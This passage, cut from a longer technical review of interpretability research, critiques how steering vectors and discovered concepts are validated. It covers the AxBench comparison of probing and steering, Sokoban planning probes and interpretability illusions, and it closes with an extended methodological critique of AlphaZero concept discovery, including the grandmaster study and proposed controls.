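With β = 0.01, the rule mostly shrinks the activation. At α = 0.5, it halves z and adds a vector only 0.5 percent as long as the original z. Shrinking alone can change the preferred move, because constant terms in later layers then have more influence. The added vector could still matter if it is sparse. In a layer with 16,384 units, a unit's typical (root-mean-square) value is ‖z‖/128, or about 0.8 percent of the activation's length. If all of v's weight were on one unit, the rule would add about 0.64 times this typical value to that unit, which is more than the 0.5 times that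 a typical unit keeps after shrinking.

Separating these effects would require one run that only shrinks the activation and others that add random vectors. Schut and colleagues describe neither control for this test. A random vector spread over all 16,384 units would be a poor match for a sparse vector because it would barely change any single unit. Shuffling v's weights among the units would give a random vector with the same length and sparsity.

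The team also fitted the vectors to the search's preferred lines in the same sets of 100 puzzles, so the test isn't independent. If the search usually finds the solution, amplifying a vector may push the network towards the search's choice even if the vector doesn't isolate the theme. One could check this by amplifying the "square vacancy" vector on "open files" puzzles. If the vector represents its theme rather than better play in general, it should help less there than on its own puzzles.

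The experiment gives some evidence that held-out accuracy is a proxy for a vector's quality, but it compares different themes, with one vector per theme, all found by the same method. Themes with high accuracy might be the ones where AlphaZero is easiest to influence, so the result doesn't show that held-out accuracy can identify the best of several vectors for one concept.

### Several vectors for the same concept

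Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made that comparison for 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma-2 language models. They measured how well each method detected a concept in new text and how well it steered the model to include the concept in its answers. For steering, another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one gives a zero overall. They chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and evaluated it on the other half.

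| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The top three methods are almost equally good at detection, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. The linear classifier steers slightly worse than the first principal component, which is a much poorer detector. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering. Across all eight activation-based methods in the benchmark, the rank correlation between detection and steering is only about 0.29.

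Part of the classifier's deficit may come from how Wu and colleagues set the steering strength. They multiplied each candidate strength by the vector's highest score on the detection data. A classifier that cancels much of the variation in the activations may have low scores, so steering with it would change the activations less. They tried 14 strengths per concept, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

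Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this by comparing vectors that cause equal side effects. They measured the side effect as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Instead of comparing only a classifier with a difference of means, they tested a continuous range of directions between the two:

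v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a setting. When λ is small, the direction gives little weight to properties that vary a lot within the groups. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means. In the earlier example, the concept moved activations along (1, 0) and noise moved them along (1, 1). There, the direction is proportional to (1, −1) when λ is just above 0, proportional to (1, −0.5) when λ = 25, and close to (1, 0) when λ is very large.

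For truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, the direction that separated best was never the one that steered best. Directions closer to the difference of means steered better. Sadeghi and Becker report the same pattern in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although their criterion also accepts ties. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56 percent stronger steering effect than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering were matched.

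Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* for a closer link between detection and steering. They matched SAE features to the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of these sites, steering with the matched features scored about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting. Filtering for features that strongly affect the output made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from better detection and labelling. However, they kept only the 50 best matches per run, while AxBench needed a vector for every concept on its list. Good detection may therefore help researchers find a few steerable features, but the best detector for a given concept may still steer poorly.

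### Steering that works only on average

Even a vector with a good average effect can fail on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the target answer as

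logit(target answer) − logit(other answer),

where a logit is the model's raw score for an answer. They then added the vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means that the vector pushes the model towards the target answer.

The slopes varied widely in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of them were negative. The average slope doesn't show this. For example, if half the questions have a slope of 3 and half have −1, the average is 1, even though the vector moves half of the answers the wrong way.

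Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. The team had balanced the training data so that the target was equally often "A" or "B", or equally often "Yes" or "No", which removed the answer format as a shortcut for the vector. Many vectors still steered the model better towards one letter or word than the other, and which one depended on the dataset.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works better for behaviours whose positive and negative activations are further apart. It also works better when the individual difference vectors point in similar directions, measured by their average cosine similarity to the steering vector. This agrees with the AlphaZero result. Separation can help predict which concepts are steerable, but it is a poor guide to which vector to use for a given concept.

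The prediction can fail when a concept is present in a form that later layers do not use directly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studied 24 families of concepts and found that the success of difference-of-means steering depends on how well a concept lines up with the projection that turns activations into word scores. A nonlinear classifier may detect a concept that does not line up with this projection, but adding the difference of means has little effect.

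Some properties may be readable but offer nothing useful to amplify. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a signal of whether an answer would be correct into an intervention, and none consistently improved success on new questions. The evaluations were small and could have missed a modest effect, but a signal that an answer is likely to be wrong doesn't contain the right answer. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when their errors were uncertain, but only 2 to 5 points more often when their errors were confident. Steering rarely corrected an error, even when the model gave the right answer in some of its other attempts.

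### Sokoban, where reading and intervention agree

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban without an explicit model of the game. They trained linear classifiers to read two concepts for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The classifiers did much better with the network's activations than with the raw board, so the network had computed something about its future moves.

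Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and the network normally takes the short one. They added the classifier's vector for "never" at squares along the short route, and its vector for the direction leading into the long route at the start of that route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

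The comparison vectors came from randomly initialised classifiers and were scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates for five trained and five random sets of vectors.

| Layer | Player's route: trained | Player's route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

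The trained vectors did better at every layer, and the gap of more than 76 points for boxes at layer 3 is very strong evidence that the network uses them. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the intervention also changed the routes that the classifiers read from the network, which suggests that the vectors altered a plan and not just the next move.

The random sets varied too much for their averages to be fully reassuring. For the player's route at layer 3, the five random sets averaged 27.8 percent with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one set succeeded in roughly 70 percent of the levels or more. A researcher who had tried only that set might have concluded that the trained vectors were barely better than random ones. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short route can make the network avoid it, and these levels offer only one other route.

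### How an intervention can mislead

A strong intervention can produce an effect that never occurs in ordinary use. Suppose ordinary scores along u range from 0 to 10, and a unit in a later layer responds only when the score exceeds 20. Adding 25 to the score activates this unit on every input and reliably changes the output. The experiment shows how the network behaves at scores of 25 or more, which no ordinary input produces.

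Large pushes also damage other abilities. In AxBench, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well with every method, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with SAE features as a form of controlled damage. A researcher can limit the damage by setting the strength a to the ordinary gap between positive and negative examples, u · (μ⁺ − μ⁻), and checking that the new scores stay within the range seen on unmodified inputs.

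An intervention can mislead even at an ordinary strength. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that a direction can appear to control a concept by activating a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but normally does not vary with the concept. Take a layer with three units:

- Unit 1 carries the concept, and later layers read it.
- Unit 2 also carries the concept, but later layers ignore it.
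- Unit 3 is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed.

A positive input gives the activation (1, 1, 0), a negative input gives (0, 0, 0), and the output is unit 1 plus unit 3. The direction u = (0, 1, 1)/√2 separates the inputs perfectly because of unit 2. Ablating u changes the positive activation to (1, 0.5, −0.5), which lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and leaves the negative activation unchanged. Transferring the positive input's score along u to the negative input gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), which raises the output from 0 to 0.5. The network normally uses unit 1 to represent the concept, although both results suggest that it uses u.

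Testing the two parts of u separately shows that unit 2 separates the inputs without affecting the output, and that unit 3 affects the output but has the same value for both inputs. In a real network, a researcher can remove the part of the vector that the next layer ignores and repeat the transfer. In the example, this leaves only unit 3, so the transfer no longer changes anything. With the vector (1, 0, 0), the effect would remain.

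Several AxBench researchers argued in a 2024 reply that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would intuitively accept, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions. If they are right, failing this check does not prove that a direction is spurious, because a network may spread one computation over parts that look irrelevant on their own. Researchers can still use the check to see whether the part of a vector that affects the output is also the part that varies with the concept.

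### Controls for an intervention

The simplest check is to run the intervention at zero strength, which should reproduce the original output exactly. The study of looped language models did this before trying any directions, and confirmed that the effect grew with strength. After these checks, a failure to steer is less likely to be due to a software error.

Random directions of the same length show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the network at all. A researcher needs this comparison as well as the separate test of whether random directions can separate the examples. The Sokoban results show that one random direction is not enough. Under the p-value formula used for swapped labels, a researcher needs at least 19 to reach p = 0.05.

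A random direction of the same length may still be too easy to beat, because activations vary little along most directions in a large layer and later layers may barely respond to a push along one of them. The difference between two randomly chosen activations, scaled to the same length, gives a control that follows the network's ordinary variation. Sadeghi and Becker instead compared their "unknown" vector with a random direction scaled to have the same side effect on neutral text. A random direction may need a longer push to reach that side effect, which would make it a stronger control.

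Vectors for other concepts, suggested earlier as a control for ablation, can also serve as a control for amplification. If vectors for formality and length make a model's answers as polite as a politeness vector does, the experiment has not shown that the model uses the politeness direction in particular. The researcher should also measure outcomes that the concept should not affect. If a politeness vector also changes the model's answers to arithmetic problems, its effect is not limited to politeness.

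## Judging a concept that has no label

A researcher testing a politeness vector knows which request in a new pair is polite, but nobody knows in advance which example in a pair shows a discovered concept. The AlphaZero study instead uses the program's own search to determine which line of play in each pair is positive. If a vector orders new pairs correctly, it corresponds to something that tends to accompany AlphaZero's choices, but the result doesn't show what that is.

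Even the claim that a pattern recurs needs a baseline, because a discovered vector can have many prototypes (positions where its constraints hold) without meaning anything. Schut and colleagues searched for prototypes among 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games, using lines five or ten positions deep. If a worthless vector had an independent 50% chance of meeting the constraint at each of five depths, it would pass at 1 position in 32 and so have more than 900 prototypes. The real number would probably be higher, because consecutive positions resemble each other.

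### Does the vector only track who is winning?

AlphaZero's preferred line maximizes its estimate of the position's value at each move. The team chose the inferior lines because they had a lower value, fewer visits or both. A direction meaning "good for the player to move" could therefore satisfy the constraints without representing any particular plan. This is an inference from how the team selected the pairs, and neither the preprint nor the thesis describes a test of it.

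The risk is greater when a concept concerns only one player. AlphaZero's activations take the viewpoint of the player to move, which changes after every move. A position that is good for AlphaZero is bad for an opponent who is about to move, so a vector for "good for the player to move" should score higher in the preferred line at every second position and lower at the positions in between. This vector fits the constraints well for a one-player concept because the team then compares only every second position. It shouldn't fit when the constraints cover every depth, though a vector for another correlate might. For example, the search visits a line more often partly because the network already favours its moves, so a vector could track how natural the moves look.

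One test is to check the vector on pairs whose two lines have nearly equal values. Some such pairs should exist, because a gap in visits is enough for a line to count as inferior. If the vector orders these pairs as well as the others, value doesn't explain its success.

Another test is to fit a direction to AlphaZero's own value estimates, remove it from the activations and score the pairs again. If a new classifier can no longer recover the value and the vector still separates the pairs, the vector has passed a demanding test. A vector that fails may still represent a real concept, because good plans improve a position, so a concept that captures them partly overlaps with value.

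Researchers could also fit one generic vector to preferred and inferior lines from thousands of unrelated positions. If this vector orders a candidate vector's held-out pairs as well as the candidate does, they have little reason to think the candidate represents a separate concept.

### Teachability

Schut and colleagues define a concept as knowledge that one agent can pass on to another, so their first filter tests whether a weaker network can learn from the prototypes. The teacher is the fully trained AlphaZero, and the student is a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. For each concept, they use the latest checkpoint that chooses the same move as the teacher in less than 20 percent of the test positions.

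The researchers split the prototypes into a training set and a test set. They train the student on the first set by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its move probabilities and the teacher's, then count how often the two networks choose the same move on the test set. For comparison, they train another student on random data. In Schut's thesis, these data are random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the preprint's appendix, they are prototypes of a random vector, which make a better control because choosing them repeats the selection step.

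In the examples shown, students learned faster from a concept's prototypes than from random positions. The team estimates that 50 epochs (passes through the training set) on a few prototypes gave an improvement that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 epochs of self-play.

This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. Both accounts attribute that figure to the 20 percent rule for choosing a student, and neither gives a minimum for how much the student had to learn. We therefore can't tell how many concepts failed because students couldn't learn them and how many failed because every available checkpoint already agreed with the teacher too often.

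A vector can pass without representing a concept if its prototypes are simply good training material. The thesis contains a hint of this. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The part of the improvement that is specific to the concept is

(P_c − R_c) − (P_r − R_r),

where P and R are the gains from training on prototypes and on random positions, and the subscripts c and r show whether the test used the concept's prototypes or random positions. Suppose that training on prototypes raises agreement by 30 points on new prototypes and 20 points on random positions, while training on random positions raises both by 5. The specific gain is then 25 − 15 = 10 points, not 30.

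The prototypes might also resemble each other only because they share a narrow feature. For example, a vector that responds to one pawn structure would select similar positions, and practice on some of them would help with the rest. Schut argues that the separate test set rules out memorisation, but that holds only if no game has positions in both sets. If the 30,000 positions came from the 1,308 self-play games, there were about 23 per game on average. A random vector with as few nonzero weights as the candidate would be a fairer control than a dense one, because it could also select positions that share a narrow feature.

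### Novelty

The second filter compares the activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with those from the same number of positions in human games. For each set, a singular value decomposition gives perpendicular directions of length 1, ordered by how much they contribute to the activations. The researchers rebuild the concept vector v as well as possible from the first k directions of each set and subtract the errors:

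novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖².

Here the hᵢ come from human games, the aᵢ come from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the best-fitting weights. A positive score means AlphaZero's directions rebuild v more accurately than the human ones do. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1 percent.

The directions in the printed formula come from matrices whose columns have 17,184 entries, one per position, but v has 16,384 entries, one per unit. The team therefore presumably used the other set of singular vectors.

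Because the directions are perpendicular, the formula simplifies to

novelty = Σ (v · aᵢ)² − Σ (v · hᵢ)².

For example, if v = (1, 0), the first human direction is (0.6, 0.8) and AlphaZero's is (0.8, 0.6), then the score for k = 1 is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

The filter therefore measures whether v lies closer to the main directions in AlphaZero's games than to those in human games, which doesn't establish whether people know the idea. If AlphaZero reaches blocked positions more often than people do, a vector for blocked positions could pass even though every grandmaster understands them. Differences in openings or game length could have the same effect. The filter also counts a tiny positive difference as much as a large one.

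The comparison favours AlphaZero because the team computed the vectors from its games. A random direction would have about a 50% chance of a positive score at any one k, and a lower chance of scoring positive at every k. The 72.9% that passed is clearly higher, but familiar concepts fitted to AlphaZero's games might pass just as often. The preprint and thesis don't report this baseline, which could be measured by fitting vectors for space and king safety to those games and counting how many pass.

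Schut acknowledges that novelty in chess is partly subjective. A new idea may be a known principle applied to an unfamiliar position, and any description in words will make it sound like something players already know.

### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions of some kind. They spent two hours solving puzzles made from the prototypes, one hour studying AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and two hours solving new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player had three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, for a total of 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeated puzzles twice.

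An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written comments didn't reveal faulty reasoning. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of solved puzzles:

| Player | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2.

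Schut reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error is too small. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and with eight gains, three ties, two losses and a total of 11, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 that the reported figures imply. That would still be statistically significant if the results for the 13 concepts were independent, but they come from only four players. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve 1 time in 16.

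The more serious problem is that there was no control group. Randomly assigning puzzles to the first and last phases makes a difference in difficulty less likely, though with four puzzles per concept a difference could still affect the results. Random assignment also doesn't show what the players learned. The team had kept only positions where a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred a different move, so players could have improved on the puzzles for any concept by learning to consider less natural moves. The players also weren't told which puzzles shared a concept, so to learn a particular concept they would have had to notice the grouping themselves.

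The thesis lists most of these limitations. Schut calls the study a proof of concept because of its size and notes that the puzzles varied in difficulty and quality. She adds that concepts a network can learn may not suit people. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. She attributes this to overthinking, and it would make the measured gain too small. The team also didn't require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, so a player could lose a point for an equally good move.

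Schut also concedes that the study had no baseline for improvement on an unseen concept, so the players may have learned more generally how engines play. She doubts that this effect was large, since all four already worked extensively with engines, and argues that general learning would be useful anyway. That is a reasonable defence of the training, but not of the claim that each vector captures a separate concept. To support that claim, the last phase would need to include equally hard puzzles on concepts the player hadn't studied. If players improved more on the concepts they had studied, general learning could not explain the difference.

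### Reading the top-scoring examples

The most direct way to interpret a discovered vector is to look at the inputs that fit it best. For one AlphaZero concept, a grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the four later ones. In one early puzzle, AlphaZero advances a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's position, then retreats the bishop. In another, it makes a quiet queen move before pushing a pawn in front of its own king. In a later puzzle, a bishop move forces a rook onto a more passive square.

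Schut describes the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, along with some tactics, but admits that the common thread is "perhaps not immediately clear". Her description would fit many strong moves. People are good at finding a theme in any small collection, and these readers knew the examples were supposed to share one.

A blind test would be more convincing. An expert could see three prototype positions for one vector and one for another, and try to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. All four positions should have similar values and come from different openings. Otherwise the expert might succeed by noticing who is winning or which opening the players chose.

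### Links to labelled concepts

Schut and colleagues also built a graph that connects discovered vectors to known ones. They calculated how strongly each concept was present in a sample of positions, then used regression to predict each discovered concept from the labelled ones and each labelled concept from the discovered ones. They added a directed link wherever a coefficient was significant at the 5 percent level.

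The graph contains 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, or 29 percent. At that significance level, about 31,000 links would be expected by chance, so many are probably real, but any single link is weak evidence. The team therefore focuses on the strongest links.

For the concept with the provocative bishop move, one of the strongest links is a positive one to "space". The link in the other direction is negative, which the team explains by saying that space is easier to gain when a player has little of it. This may be right, but an explanation that could fit either a positive or a negative link is hard to test.

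The graph also couldn't show whether a vector was really tracking Stockfish's overall evaluation, the obvious candidate for the value confound, because that evaluation was not among the labelled concepts included. Schut and colleagues included a labelled concept only if its vector satisfied more than 90 percent of the held-out constraints. The vector for Stockfish's total score satisfied 70 percent at layer 19 and 60 percent at layer 23, and the vectors for the three variants of the total satisfied at most 80 percent.

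The team tested the graph by training students on two concepts. For each, they compared the students' progress on five linked and five unlinked concepts, after subtracting the progress of students trained on random positions. The students improved significantly more on the linked concepts, which supports using the links as evidence that concepts are related. However, linked concepts tend to occur in the same positions, so the students may have improved more on them because they had practised on similar boards.

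### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

A vector fitted to one starting position may apply only to that position. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) instead learned 2,048 features from many positions at once. The features were learned from activations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Each input combines the activation for a starting position with the activation for a later position, from either a preferred or an inferior line.

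The autoencoder has common features c, which should describe the starting position, and differentiating features d, which should describe what distinguishes the two lines. Besides the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, training minimises

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The first term is zero when the common features are the same in both lines, and the second is zero when no differentiating feature is active in both. A further term trains a linear classifier to recognise the preferred line from d. This design doesn't avoid the value confound, because a feature for "this side is winning" would be rewarded by the classifier term.

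The features distinguished the lines poorly. A linear classifier recognised preferred lines with an F1 score of 0.54 from the common features, 0.57 from the differentiating ones and 0.58 from both. Random guessing would score 0.50 if the groups were equally large. Poupart writes that the common features did better, which contradicts the published scores.

These low scores are weak evidence about the AlphaZero vectors. They might suggest that there is no strong general direction for "preferred line", which would count against the value confound, but the classifier reads activations for one square of the board at a time, while value depends on the whole board. It also judges each position separately, whereas the AlphaZero constraints compare two positions from the same search. And Poupart didn't require a minimum gap in value between the lines.

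Poupart interprets features from the positions that activate them most and, by his own account, cherry-picked the examples. One feature seems to respond to the protection of pieces and another to threats by a rook. He also shows two unwanted kinds of feature. One responds mainly to a single corner square whatever the position, and the other is active almost everywhere in one line of play but inactive in an arbitrarily chosen position. The top-scoring examples of the latter might all come from that line, which would make them look coherent. Researchers should count how many different games the examples come from before looking for a theme.

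### Automated descriptions

People can't read all the examples for thousands of vectors. A common solution, which Heap and colleagues examined, is to have a language model describe a feature and then use the description to predict which inputs activate it. A vague or mistaken description should produce poor predictions.

Recent evidence suggests that a good prediction score is useful but easy to overinterpret. In 2025, Heap and colleagues obtained high scores from random models, so an accurate description of a feature doesn't show that training produced it. In AxBench, also from 2025, a feature's existing label was a poor guide to how well the feature would detect the concept.

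A description can also be accurate only for the kind of input it was based on. The "living room" feature studied by Kantamneni and colleagues worked poorly in French. A description based on English examples would probably have left this out, and testing it on new English examples wouldn't have revealed the omission.

The 2026 results of Scherbakov and colleagues are more encouraging, since a language model confirmed at least one natural example for each of their 1,036 contrasts. But those concepts had descriptions before anyone computed the vectors, and it is easier to confirm that a high-scoring passage fits a known description than to work out the description from the passages.

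Poupart avoids using language models to describe chess features because they add another black box, and instead groups the features by their activation patterns. Grouping makes a large collection easier to browse, but someone still has to decide what each group means.

Chess experts could do the prediction test themselves. One expert would write a description from half of a vector's prototypes, and others would use it to pick out the remaining prototypes from a mixture that also contains other AlphaZero positions with similar values. Suppose the description is "White gains space" and it fits 80 percent of the prototypes but also 60 percent of the other positions. Experts who followed it would correctly reject only 40 percent of the other positions, so with equal numbers of each they would be right 60 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure with sparse random vectors would show how much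 of that success comes from the experts' ability to find a theme in any set of positions.
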